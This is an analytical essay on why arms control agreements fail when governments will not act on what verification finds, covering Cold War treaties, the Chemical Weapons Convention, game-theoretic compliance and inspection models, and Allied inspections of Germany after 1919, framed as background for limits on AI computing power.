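# Why Arms Control Agreements Fail When Verification Works but the Parties Are Unwilling, and What This Means for Limits on AI Computing Power

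## What treaty verification does, and what it leaves to governments

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that governments may build, keep, test or use. Most of the important ones also give the parties some way of checking on each other. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines this checking, or verification, as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are complying. A treaty's verification machinery consists of the legal rights, instruments and organisations that the parties use for this.

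Some arms control treaties have failed even though inspectors or satellites detected the violation, because a government gained by cheating, preferred not to accuse a cheat, or had never wanted the limit. This history is relevant to a newer proposal that the United States and China limit their AI compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Engineers can work out what can be checked in a data centre, but most of the evidence on whether the two governments would want to check, and would act on what they found, comes from agreements on older weapons.

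### A hidden factory

Suppose two rival states agree to stop making a certain missile, and one of them later starts assembling it again inside a tractor factory. That state will face consequences only if others detect the work through monitoring, judge that it breaks the agreement, accuse the state of cheating, and respond.

Monitoring collects signs of a possible violation. A rival's satellites might photograph a new rail spur at a tractor works, a second fence, and lorries that come only at night, none of which proves that the works is making missiles. Instruments collect such signs well, and money can improve them, but somebody has to decide how sensitive to make the system. A large country has many fenced factories, so a system that flags too readily will raise many false alarms. The physicist Allan Krass points out in *Verification*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace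 Research Institute (SIPRI), that screening out more false alarms also raises the chance of missing a real violation.

Next, a government has to judge what the signs mean. Analysts compare the photographs with intercepted messages and whatever else they have, and what they pass up to ministers is usually a probability. The machinery helps here without settling the matter, as a dispute over Soviet nuclear tests showed. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. American seismometers could record the Soviet explosions, but to turn a tremor into a yield, analysts had to correct for geological differences between the two countries' test sites, and they disagreed about the correction. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalls that in 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on testing, the US agencies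 split three against three on whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 pointed the other way, and President Bush dropped the charge in 1990. Hafemeister thinks politics drove the 1987 finding, because it relieved pressure for a complete test ban. (His own department had been on the other side of the tie, so some discount is in order, but the later measurements did go his way.)

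Now suppose the analysts are sure about the tractor works. Their government still has to decide whether to make an accusation, and whether to do so privately or publicly. An accusation can expose an intelligence source or wreck other negotiations, and a public one tends to make the accused government defend whoever was responsible. In the United States, the readiness to accuse the Soviet Union changed with the president. Krass argues in the SIPRI book that the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations judged Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements on long-range nuclear weapons to be excellent, and that the Reagan administration rejected those agreements on the same evidence. His account simplifies a little, since some of the charges from the Reagan years were right. Hafemeister, who is scathing about official compliance reports, still counts the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk as a clear-cut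 breach of the treaty limiting missile defences.

The last step is responding to a suspected violation. SIPRI lists options ranging from ignoring the incident and hoping it will not recur, through quiet diplomacy and public charges, to retaliation and abandoning the treaty. Krass then sets the subject aside, arguing that response cannot accurately be called part of verification. UNIDIR and VERTIC say that nothing in a treaty's compliance procedures guarantees that the other parties will act on credible evidence, so a violation could continue even if the evidence were perfect. The other parties may hold back out of expediency or because they cannot agree that the breach was intentional.

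Verification systems monitor what the parties do and help a good deal in judging whether they are complying. Accusing a party of a violation and responding to it are political choices, and a government can decline to do either.

### The tools, and who has to pick them up

National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other instruments for monitoring another state from outside its territory. They do not require the monitored state's permission, and US–Soviet treaties from 1972 onwards forbade each side to interfere with the other's instruments or impede them by deliberate concealment. None of those treaties defined the term, partly because, according to the SIPRI book, the United States did not want to list its more secret sensors.

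On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place on a party's territory. Most visits, some of them at short notice, are to sites that the host has declared. They make cheating difficult at those sites but do little to prevent it at an undeclared site, such as a tractor factory.

A challenge inspection is an on-site inspection of a suspect, undeclared place, made at another party's demand. It is formally a monitoring tool, but demanding one implies that the host may be cheating, so a government cannot use it without partly accusing the host.

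A consultative commission is a standing body in which the parties discuss suspected violations in private. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up under the SALT agreements, where each side could ask about a strange radar or missile test without a public quarrel. Such a commission cannot break a deadlock between its members.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can have a right to inspect and never use it. Since the convention took effect in 1997, any party has been able to request a challenge inspection, the strongest tool in the treaty. None had done so by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate. The inspectors still train for one, and 13 of them practised reconnaissance and sampling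 with live chemical agents in Slovakia in May 2025. Governments have prepared less diligently. Of the 193 parties, 51 had not named the point of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies for them. Timidity alone does not explain the lack of requests, because governments have asked the OPCW for ad hoc missions instead, in Syria, Britain and Ukraine among other places.

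Inspections go differently when the host government is willing. In January 2026, inspectors spent three days at a Syrian military base that held undeclared items, after the Syrian authorities had sent them the information they needed to travel safely (OPCW, 2026). That March, a UN official, Adedeji Ebo, told the Security Council that inspectors had visited more than 20 locations in a year and that over a hundred more might have links to the former government's chemical weapons (Rev, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26*, 2026). Syria was under the same convention before and after its change of government, but the new government wanted the old programme found.

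### How good is good enough

No government can check everything, so officials need a standard for when verification is good enough. The best-known one comes from Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, who defended the INF Treaty at Senate hearings. In that 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their ground-launched intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles. Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect the other side exceeding the limits "in any militarily significant way" in time to respond effectively and deny it the benefit. Hafemeister, a former Senate committee staffer, takes the wording from a 1992 committee report. Nitze had told the National Press Club much the same on 15 December 1987, in an address filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

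On this standard, verification is sound if it can detect a violation large enough to matter, early enough for others to respond. It does not have to find every missile. Nitze told the senators that no regime could rule out a few hidden ones, as Belcher (1988) reported in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* for the *Washington Times*. He argued that the Soviet Union could not flight-test hidden missiles, so they would eventually become too unreliable to depend on. In the CIA file he adds that American monitors would also notice the crew training and base upkeep that a violation big enough to be useful would require.

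The idea was older than Nitze's phrase. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, officials called the standard "adequate" verification, and the SIPRI book quotes a definition from that period that is nearly the same as Nitze's. It held that American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for an effective response. The Reagan administration changed the word to "effective", which Krass, writing in 1985, interpreted as a move to a stricter standard. But when the administration needed the Senate to approve its own treaty, Nitze, its adviser, used a test very similar to the old one. In 1992 the Secretary of State, James Baker, added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk.

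The standard depends on what counts as "militarily significant", which no instrument measures. UNIDIR and VERTIC say that it depends partly on whether the parties are enemies or allies. Krass borrows a division of American opinion into three schools. The "substantive" school cared only about cheating that could shift the military balance. Since both arsenals were enormous, such cheating would have to be enormous too, and therefore hard to hide. The "legalistic" school held that every breach mattered, because a state that gets away with small ones will try larger ones. Members of the "metaphysical" school started from suspicion, and no evidence could satisfy them. The SIPRI book quotes their motto: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

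A similar dispute arose at the INF hearings. According to Belcher, Senator Jesse Helms cited a classified estimate from the Pentagon's intelligence agency that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 more medium-range missiles than the 650 it had declared, while the CIA and the State Department accepted the Soviet number. Nitze replied that the declared figures were generally within the range of American estimates. Whether the possible extra missiles made the verification unsound depended on how useful one thought they would be without testing.

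So a government that dislikes a treaty can nearly always call its verification inadequate, and one that likes it can dismiss real breaches. For past cases, a rougher test is whether the other parties learned of the violation while they could still do something about it. If they did, the verification was adequate, whatever they said about it at the time. Nitze's standard requires that a response be possible, but not that any government be willing to make one.

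### Unwilling, as opposed to unable or mistaken

A government can be unwilling in three ways, and each depends on what it gains from one course of action compared with another.

The government with the tractor works may see no gain from the limit. It might have signed under pressure while believing that it would do at least as well in an open arms race. In that case it has no reason to help the treaty succeed, and its rival may learn nothing new from good monitoring.

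A government may also value the limit on its rival but still expect to gain by cheating. It prefers the treaty to a race, but it would most like to have the treaty and a secret factory, and it thinks the chance of being both caught and punished is too small to outweigh the gain. Better monitoring can help deter such a government if somebody responds to what the monitors find.

Finally, the injured side may be unwilling to respond. Even with photographs of the violation, it may decide to do nothing because responding would harm it at least as much as the violation does. It might need the violator's help elsewhere, fear a war, or have voters who oppose rearmament.

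Many breaches involve none of these, and some come from an inability to comply. In 1975 the US government discovered that CIA researchers had kept samples of biological toxins after President Nixon ordered them destroyed. The SIPRI book classes this as an unintended violation, because the government's policy was to comply and the CIA failed to carry it out. Inability also delayed the visit to the Syrian base, which Syria and the OPCW postponed in 2025 because neither could guarantee the inspectors' security.

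Other breaches come from honest disputes over wording or procedure. For ten days in March 1990, Soviet officials refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk because they objected to the American procedures. The X-rays resumed once the Americans changed the procedures. Hafemeister attributes most of the INF violations on the official American list to sloppiness and disputes of this kind.

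The division between what verification does and what it leaves to governments is not always clear. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was scrapping some SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate, and Washington learned that there were 72 of them in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union answered that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. The US government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. But according to a Senate report that Hafemeister quotes, the American negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the missiles that the United States shared with West Germany. Both sides had deliberately left the gap open. The treaty's verification system did not find the missiles, so the episode provides little evidence of what governments do when verification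 works. Treaties without a verification system, such as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, cannot provide direct evidence of that either.

### The thesis and what would count against it

The thesis is that once verification is sound, an agreement lasts only if the governments in it benefit from using the findings. Better monitoring instruments can deter a government that would cheat because it expects to get away with it, but only if other governments respond to violations. They do little about a government that never wanted the limit or one that would rather not know about violations.

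Other experts have said similar things. Krass ends the SIPRI book by saying that no amount of verification can substitute for political will. George Perkovich and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment (2010) argue that even perfect verification of a ban on nuclear weapons would leave the problem of deterring and defeating a state that chose to break it. These are informed judgements rather than empirical tests. UNIDIR and VERTIC give the main reason to doubt them. They say that the promise of credible verification can persuade a government to sign, and that successful inspections can build trust between the parties. If this effect is large, willingness depends partly on verification, and it makes little sense to treat the two as separate causes.

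Three findings would therefore weaken the thesis. The first is a limit that held for years because of inspections, even though a party would have preferred an open race. The second is a hostile government that became willing to accept limits because of inspections. The third is that the famous failures were failures of detection, in which the other parties learned of the violation too late to act.

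The thesis also can't be tested if a treaty's collapse counts as proof that the parties were unwilling. Evidence of unwillingness has to come from other sources: what ministers wrote to each other at the time, what they did with the inspectors' reports, and what they were already paying to build.

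## When complying pays: detection, response and the gain from cheating

Under Nitze's standard, verification is sound if the injured side could respond in time, but a government considering cheating cares more about whether that side would respond. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, worked out the implications when most of the arms control debate was about how to catch violators.

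### Iklé's argument

Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He made the case to a wider public in his *Foreign Affairs* article *After Detection* (1961).

Detection harms a violator only if other governments respond to it, so their response determines whether the violator gains from cheating. Even a nearly perfect inspection system will therefore fail to deter a government that believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Iklé concluded that planners must study how an opponent could escape the penalty as well as detection.

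Not everyone accepted this. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, American officials relaxed their verification standards in the SALT years partly because they assumed that the mere possibility of detection deterred violations. (Heritage, a conservative think tank, was attacking those officials and may have simplified what they believed.)

Iklé sorted the possible consequences for a violator into four kinds, starting with world opinion. He had little faith in world opinion because the public forgets quickly and gets angry only if the evidence looks authoritative and impartial.

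The injured country can also react politically, for instance with sanctions. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and he doubted they would achieve much without military measures behind them. International organisations might help keep up the pressure, but a violator could also exploit their weaknesses.

Military measures can restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement. If the violator has built 50 forbidden missiles, the injured country builds the missiles it had given up. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent. He summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even," because a violator who escapes detection gains an advantage and one who gets caught is back where it would have been without the agreement.

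The injured country can go beyond restoration by treating the violation as evidence of aggressive intentions, giving up on negotiated restraint and arming more heavily than if there had never been a treaty. A country that expects this response has to consider that a violation could leave it worse off than before it signed. Iklé thought this prospect a better deterrent than restoration, but carrying out the response requires what he called a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which must pay more for defence and accept a more dangerous competition. The injured country therefore has more reason to avoid this response than to avoid restoration.

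Cost was one of several reasons Iklé gave for expecting injured countries to hold back. A government may see its long-term policies as more important than responding to a past violation. Some of its citizens will oppose any military step because it raises the risk of nuclear war. The violator, knowing this, can exploit this reluctance.

### The same question forty years later

In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) asked how much of this pessimism was still justified. Iklé had been thinking almost entirely of a nuclear test ban. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing commissions, inspectorates or regular review conferences, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for several of them. Governments had also learned much about when sanctions work.

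Other changes since 1961 had made responding harder. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it could hardly restore the balance by rebuilding its own stock if Russia cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. Its friends and allies had come to distrust American evidence of violations, though Roberts added that some must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to help punish a violator. He found few cases in which other governments had restored compliance, except where the violator's regime had changed. He concluded that the context had changed fundamentally but the problem "has changed hardly at all."

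Roberts's two main examples of failure were North Korea and Iraq, and only the first has held up well. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and again in 2009. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) reports that the forces that invaded Iraq in 2003 found that virtually all the banned weapons were gone, and that Iraq had destroyed most of its undeclared stocks soon after the 1991 war. Iraq had violated its duty to disclose for twelve years but had largely disarmed as required, so outside pressure may have achieved more than anyone could see in 2001.

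### The compliance condition

Iklé argued in words, but a little algebra makes it easier to see how much detection and response each contribute. For each of the two states that agreed to stop making a missile, the agreement can turn out in four ways, listed here from best to worst with made-up values.

| Payoff | What happens | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | The state cheats and nobody answers | 10 |
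| C | Both states keep to the limit | 6 |
| R | Both states race openly | 2 |
| S | The state keeps to the limit while the other cheats unanswered | 0 |

(R stands for the race here, though game theorists often use it for the reward of mutual cooperation.) With the payoffs in this order, the two states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each would most like to cheat without the other responding, but both prefer mutual restraint to a race.

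Let p be the chance that the other side detects a violation in time to do something about it. Let q be the chance that, having detected it, the other side responds in a way that puts both states back in the race. A cheating state then ends up with R with probability pq and keeps T otherwise, so on average it gets

pqR + (1 − pq)T.

A state that complies gets C. Complying pays if C is at least as large as the average return from cheating, and rearranging gives

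pq ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The numerator is the gain from cheating successfully instead of complying, and the denominator is the loss from ending up in a race instead of cheating successfully. In the example, the fraction is (10 − 6) / (10 − 2), so pq must be at least 0.5.

If the inspectors are perfect (p = 1) but the violator puts the chance of a response at only 0.3 (q = 0.3), cheating brings 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 on average, which is more than the 6 from complying. Better monitoring can't help, because p is already at its maximum. If the inspectors are mediocre (p = 0.6) but a response is very likely (q = 0.9), pq is 0.54 and cheating brings only about 5.7, so complying is the better choice.

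Better monitoring also deters more when a response is likely. Raising the chance of detection, p, from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.18 to pq when the chance of a response, q, is 0.9, but only 0.06 when q is 0.3. A government that buys more satellites but leaves q at 0.3 therefore gets a third of the added deterrence it would get with q at 0.9.

Monitoring can also deter cheating by making it less valuable, which counts somewhat against the thesis. Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, calculates deterrence from both the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the evader, since inspections affect both. A state that has to hide its factory builds fewer missiles, builds them more slowly and can't test them, which was Nitze's point about the INF Treaty. If hiding cuts the value of successful cheating from 10 to 7, the fraction falls from 0.5 to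 0.2. The reluctant responder with q = 0.3 is then enough to deter cheating, provided that p is at least about 0.67. Inspections can thus make up for some of the injured state's reluctance to respond. If there were no chance of a response, inspections would have to make cheating worth no more than complying.

The algebra also suggests that Iklé slightly underrated restoration as a penalty. "Tails we're even" is true if the violator compares itself with a state that never had a treaty, but a violator that valued the treaty loses the difference between C and R, which is 4 points in the example. Restoring the race is therefore a real penalty for such a state and almost none for a state that expected little from the limit. A response that went beyond restoration would increase the penalty. If it left the violator at −6 instead of 2, pq would need to reach only 0.25, and a q of 0.3 would again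 be enough with good inspectors. But such a response would probably also do more harm to the injured country, which would lower q.

### Three kinds of unwillingness

We can now write the three kinds of unwillingness as conditions on the payoffs. Each state has its own T, C, R and S, so a treaty may suit one party but not the other.

*No gain from the limit* means that C is no greater than R. As C falls towards R, the fraction (T − C) / (T − R) rises towards 1. When C equals R, the state is indifferent between complying and cheating even if detection and response are both certain. When C is below R, the fraction is greater than 1. No probability of detection and response can be that high, so inspectors can't give the state a reason to comply.

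*Cheating pays* means that C is greater than R and pq is less than the fraction. Other governments can change the mind of a state in this position in several ways, including by improving monitoring, making their response more believable and making the treaty worth more to it.

*Acquiescing pays* means that, for the injured state, S is no less than R. If the other party can see that the injured state gains nothing by responding, it will expect no response, which makes q zero, and cheating will then pay if it prefers T to C.

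These conditions can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because a state that never wanted the limit and a state that expects to get away with breaking it may build the same kind of hidden factory. If a response became more likely, the state that expected to get away with it would stop, while the state that never wanted the limit would either comply grudgingly for as long as some other pressure lasted or leave the agreement.

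### Why a threat to respond may not be believable

Treaty drafters can write a response into the text, but they can't set q, which depends on what the injured government chooses to do once it has evidence of a violation. By then the damage has begun, the treaty's benefits are in doubt, and the government must choose between a race (R) and tolerating the cheating (S). If R is greater than S, responding is in the government's own interest, and the other side has reason to expect a response. If not, responding would hurt the country that promised to do it, and the other side will discount the promise accordingly.

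In the example, the injured state gets 2 from racing and 0 from acquiescing, so it responds. But if responding would also lose it the violator's help in ending a war elsewhere, and that help is worth 3, racing yields −1. The state then does better by acquiescing, even though its satellites can detect the violation as well as before.

Small violations pose the same problem. If the hidden factory makes only a few missiles, the injured state's payoff may be 5, barely below the 6 it had when both sides complied. It won't give that up for a race worth 2. A violator can exploit this by cheating a little at a time, which is the serious argument for the "legalistic" school's insistence that every breach matters. It is also an argument for having a smaller response available, since a threat to abandon the whole treaty over a few missiles is hard to believe.

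In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling calls it a paradox of deterrence that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the country that made it, as long as the other side believes it. Pedestrians, for example, stop trucks by stepping out in front of them. Schelling adds that a country may have to deliberately acquire the intention to carry out a threat in order to persuade others. A president can make a threat more believable by publicly promising to answer any violation, or by asking Congress to fund the response in advance. Either step makes doing nothing more embarrassing, which lowers S and may bring it below R. Koch and colleagues similarly recommend that the United States decide before signing which violations are likely and how it would respond to each. They admit that governments are reluctant to publicize preparations for a partner's cheating.

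### What a long future does

The calculation so far covers a single decision, but treaties last for years. Suppose that the other side always detects a violation and always answers it, but one period late, and that the race then goes on forever. Let w be the weight that a government gives to the next period relative to this one. (If w is 0.9, it values a gain next year at nine-tenths of the same gain now.) By cheating, the government gets T once and R in every later period. By complying it gets C in every period, so complying pays if

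C / (1 − w) ≥ T + wR / (1 − w),

which simplifies to

w ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

This is the same fraction as before. In the example, the government must care about next year at least half as much as about this year.

Patience can also make up for an unreliable response if the violation is useful only while it continues. Suppose the other side has a 0.3 chance of responding each year. That chance was too low to deter cheating in the single decision, but a government that expects to run the hidden factory for years will probably face a response eventually, and complying is the better choice once w is above about 0.77. This assumes that each year's chance is independent of what happened in earlier years, which seems optimistic. A government that has tolerated a factory for three years has usually found reasons to do so, and those reasons will probably still apply in the fourth.

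Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, measures the delay in time. In this model of two states, a violator enjoys its gain for a certain detection lag, meaning the time that the other side needs to detect the violation and respond, after which both race forever. Written in the letters used here, the agreement is enforceable if

e^(−r × lag) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R),

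where r is the rate at which a government discounts the future. Impatience and slow detection do exactly the same damage, since only their product matters. With the example's payoffs and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the treaty survives a lag of almost seven years. At 50 percent a year it survives one of about 17 months.

A lag of seven years is far too long for many weapons, because the calculation assumes that a late response still returns both sides to an even race. If the violator can gain a decisive lead first, that return is impossible, and the lag has to be shorter than the response window, however patient the governments are. Fearon notes a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that takes over the state may leave its opponents too weak to retaliate.

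Fearon's main point is that a long future, which earlier theorists had concluded is good for cooperation, also makes agreements harder to reach. Before states can enforce a treaty, they have to settle its terms, and there are usually several possible treaties that both would prefer to none. Fearon's model has two, one better for each state, and each state holds out hoping the other will give in. When both governments care a great deal about the future, they hold out longer, because the better terms are worth more if they will last, and another year of waiting matters less.

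Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. They settle within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average wait is one year. By the same formula, halving the discount rate doubles the average wait to two years. These figures come from the game's slowest equilibrium, and leaders settle sooner in the others. If negotiators can propose any compromise, there is no clear theoretical prediction about the effect of a long future.

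In a lopsided treaty, the state with the worse terms has a lower C and so a stronger temptation to cheat. A negotiator who wins too much may therefore end up with a treaty that won't hold. If governments expect that no treaty on a subject would be enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously, though they may still talk to please the public or embarrass each other. The treaties available for study are therefore mostly those that the parties thought they could enforce, which makes enforcement look easier than it is.

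Fearon applies the argument to the early Cold War. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, had concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with the Soviet Union. This would be the plainest case of a government seeing no gain from a limit. Fearon thinks President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, found the race costly but expected to outlast the Soviet Union and get better terms. In a memo of June 1955, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. A government holding out for a better C behaves much like one that wants no limit, but it may sign when the terms improve or waiting becomes too expensive. One memo isn't enough to show which description fits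 the whole administration, and Fearon offers the case only as a preliminary assessment.

The political scientist Tingley argues that a state has more reason to choose conflict now if changes in relative strength may weaken its bargaining position later, and that this reason grows stronger the more the state values the future.

### What inspection games add

The compliance condition takes p as given, but in practice an inspector with a limited budget chooses where and when to look, and a violator plans around that choice. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced inspection games in the early 1960s to study this problem, with American and Soviet arms control in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that induces legal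 behaviour, against an opponent who violates strategically.

A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose the inspector loses 1 by making a visit and 10 by missing a violation, and a visit always catches a violation and leads to a response. If the inspected state never cheats, the inspector has no reason to visit and stops, and then the state cheats. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random. With the payoffs in the table, the inspector visits half the time, the same fraction as before, and the state cheats one time in ten. A harsher penalty for cheating would reduce the number of visits but not the rate of cheating, because that rate depends on the inspector's losses from visits and missed violations.

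The inspector can do better by committing in advance to visit slightly more than half the time, whatever it thinks of the state's honesty, because the state will then always comply. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this result to an inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over many periods. If the inspector can commit to its random plan, the state acts legally for as long as any visits remain. An inspectorate with a budget and a random schedule can make such a commitment fairly easily, but governments can't when they have to decide afresh each time whether to demand a challenge inspection.

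False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a state that may face a response even when it complies gains less by complying. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, which deals with the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. In the case where p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, complying is only slightly better than cheating. If a complying state faces more than about a 9 percent chance of a false alarm, and the other side is as ready to act on a false alarm as on a true one, cheating becomes the better choice again.

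Inspection games mostly take the penalty for a detected violation as given. They are therefore a good guide to raising p on a limited budget, but understanding what determines q requires studying governments.

### What the condition leaves out

The compliance condition assumes that each government acts as a single person with one set of payoffs. It also leaves out the drawbacks of inspection, although a state may refuse a limit it would otherwise want because of what the inspectors would learn. Domestic politics is a larger omission. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sanctions on Iran Won't Be Cranked Back Up*, a former Reagan administration official argues that democratic leaders oversell an agreement to their voters and then do not want to find violations, so they ignore the evidence if they can, call it inconclusive if they can't, and finally belittle the offence. Such a leader is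 better off acquiescing even if the country as a whole would gain by responding. The article is a polemic against President Obama's Iran policy, and it is selective. It presents the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk as a violation that the United States only complained about, without mentioning that the Soviet Union eventually agreed to tear it down.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is a better example of misperception. Whether a violator is deterred depends on its own estimates of p and q, and it can get either wrong. When the United States signed the treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to see it. Koch and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter the Soviet Union, whose leaders assumed that the American response would be tolerable. For some years they seemed to be right. But two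 American administrations kept insisting on nothing less than dismantling the radar, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed. Koch and colleagues concede that an earlier Soviet leadership might have held out longer.

Most treaties also have more than two parties, and a violation rarely threatens all of them equally. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. For a distant party, S is hardly worse than C, so it has no reason to take on the burden of responding, and even the threatened parties may each hope that another will respond. Koch and colleagues studied four cases, all of them violations, which they admit skews the sample. Only Krasnoyarsk ended in a peaceful success, and it was the only purely bilateral case. America's allies doubted that the Krasnoyarsk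 radar was a serious matter, and Koch and colleagues think it extremely doubtful that these allies, had they been parties to the treaty, would have kept demanding its removal for six years.

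## A state that does not want to be inspected: Germany, 1919–1927

The Allies who disarmed Germany after the First World War had far more power over it than the United States had over the Soviet Union in the Krasnoyarsk dispute. They had won the war, their troops were in the Rhineland, and the peace treaty let their inspectors go anywhere in Germany. But several governments had to agree on how to use this power, and Germany had not wanted the limits.

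Part V of the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919, required it to cut its army to 100,000 volunteers, dissolve its General Staff, and give up tanks, submarines, military aircraft and poison gas. The preamble to Part V presented these limits as a step towards limiting the armaments of all nations, but no general limitation followed. Germany therefore got little restraint from its rivals in exchange for its own, and its army leaders saw no gain from the limits. Its civilian governments, however, wanted foreign troops to leave, which the Allies could grant.

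### Access to any point in Germany

The treaty created three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for the German army, navy and air force. A French general, Charles Nollet, ran the army commission, called the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, from Berlin. Under the articles reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, inspectors could go as often as they liked to "any point whatever in German territory." The German government had to tell them where its depots and arms factories were, hand over surplus weapons, supply the labour to destroy them, and pay for the whole operation. Inspectors could visit an undeclared warehouse without waiting for a government to accuse Germany, which a challenge inspection would require.

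Article 213 provided for investigations after the commissions had left. For as long as the treaty was in force, Germany had to assist any investigation that a majority of the Council of the League of Nations considered necessary.

These powers had limits, according to *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a history written for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Article 203 gave the commissions authority only over clauses with a deadline, which made up about half of the military terms. The bans on importing arms and on military training in clubs and schools had no deadline, and nobody was sure who should supervise them. The commissions also had no means of enforcement. They had to refer violations to the Conference of Ambassadors, a weekly meeting of Allied diplomats in Paris, and the heads of government kept the major decisions for themselves.

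About 400 Allied officers carried out the inspections, supported by another 1,000 people, according to *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992), a UN study of how victors have disarmed defeated states. They completed 33,381 control missions in thirty-nine and a half months of inspections, or about 28 a day. General J. H. Morgan, a British member of the military commission, still thought the staff was far too small. Germany's bill for all three commissions was just under 29 million gold marks according to the State Department's notes, but Tanner puts it at over 38 million by 1924.

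### What the inspectors destroyed and what they were up against

By May 1922 Germany had destroyed 5,855,000 rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns, more than 13,000 aircraft and some 35 million shells and mines, according to *New York Times* figures that Tanner quotes. Allied engineers found about twice as many arms facilities as the German authorities had reported. By 1924 they had inspected nearly 7,000 factories and cleared 6,920 of them to keep operating. General Francis Bingham, the British officer in charge of armaments inspection, admitted that Germany could convert the factories back to making weapons in a war.

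Nobody knew how many weapons Germany had left. The treaty came into force nearly seven months after Germany signed it, and in the meantime the old army demobilised with no inspectors present. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into private hands. The German government said it had already destroyed other stocks, but the commission could not check this. In September 1922 the Allies were still asking for a list of what the army had held at the armistice. The inspectors could count the rifles they destroyed, but without that list they could not work out what share of the total these were.

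The treaty also left "war material" undefined. Morgan asked whether a field kitchen counted, or an unbored ingot of gun steel. Bingham's officers ruled on the difference between sporting and military rifles, and he conceded that practically the same machines made both.

Some of the resistance was petty. Inspecting officers needed a German liaison officer to get into a barracks or factory, who would fail to appear, leave halfway through the visit, or say he needed higher authority. In January 1921 the naval commission reported that such obstruction had almost stopped the destruction of weapons. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau in the autumn of 1922, although Bingham called these incidents abnormal and said the work as a whole went smoothly. Inspectors also found serious concealment, including 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns at a single plant in Saxony. The commission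 offered informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of whatever they helped it find, and paid them out of German government funds.

The army moved its most sensitive work abroad, out of the inspectors' reach. It was talking to Soviet representatives by 1921, and in March 1922 the aircraft maker Junkers signed a preliminary contract to build planes in the Soviet Union. German officers later trained pilots at Lipetsk, and German money helped build a poison gas factory near Samara, which closed in 1925 after the Soviet side complained that its partners were withholding information. A front company in the Netherlands kept Krupp's submarine designers in practice. General Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander, wrote in September 1922 that the negotiations with the Soviet Union had to take place without "even the official knowledge" of the German government. Leading ministers seem to have known roughly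 what was going on anyway.

### Was the verification sound?

The inspection commissions probably detected any large violations inside Germany. Burns and Urquidi, relying on historians who had worked through captured German documents, conclude that the commissions missed many details but no significant evasion. They also caution that people who violate treaties may not leave written evidence for historians to find.

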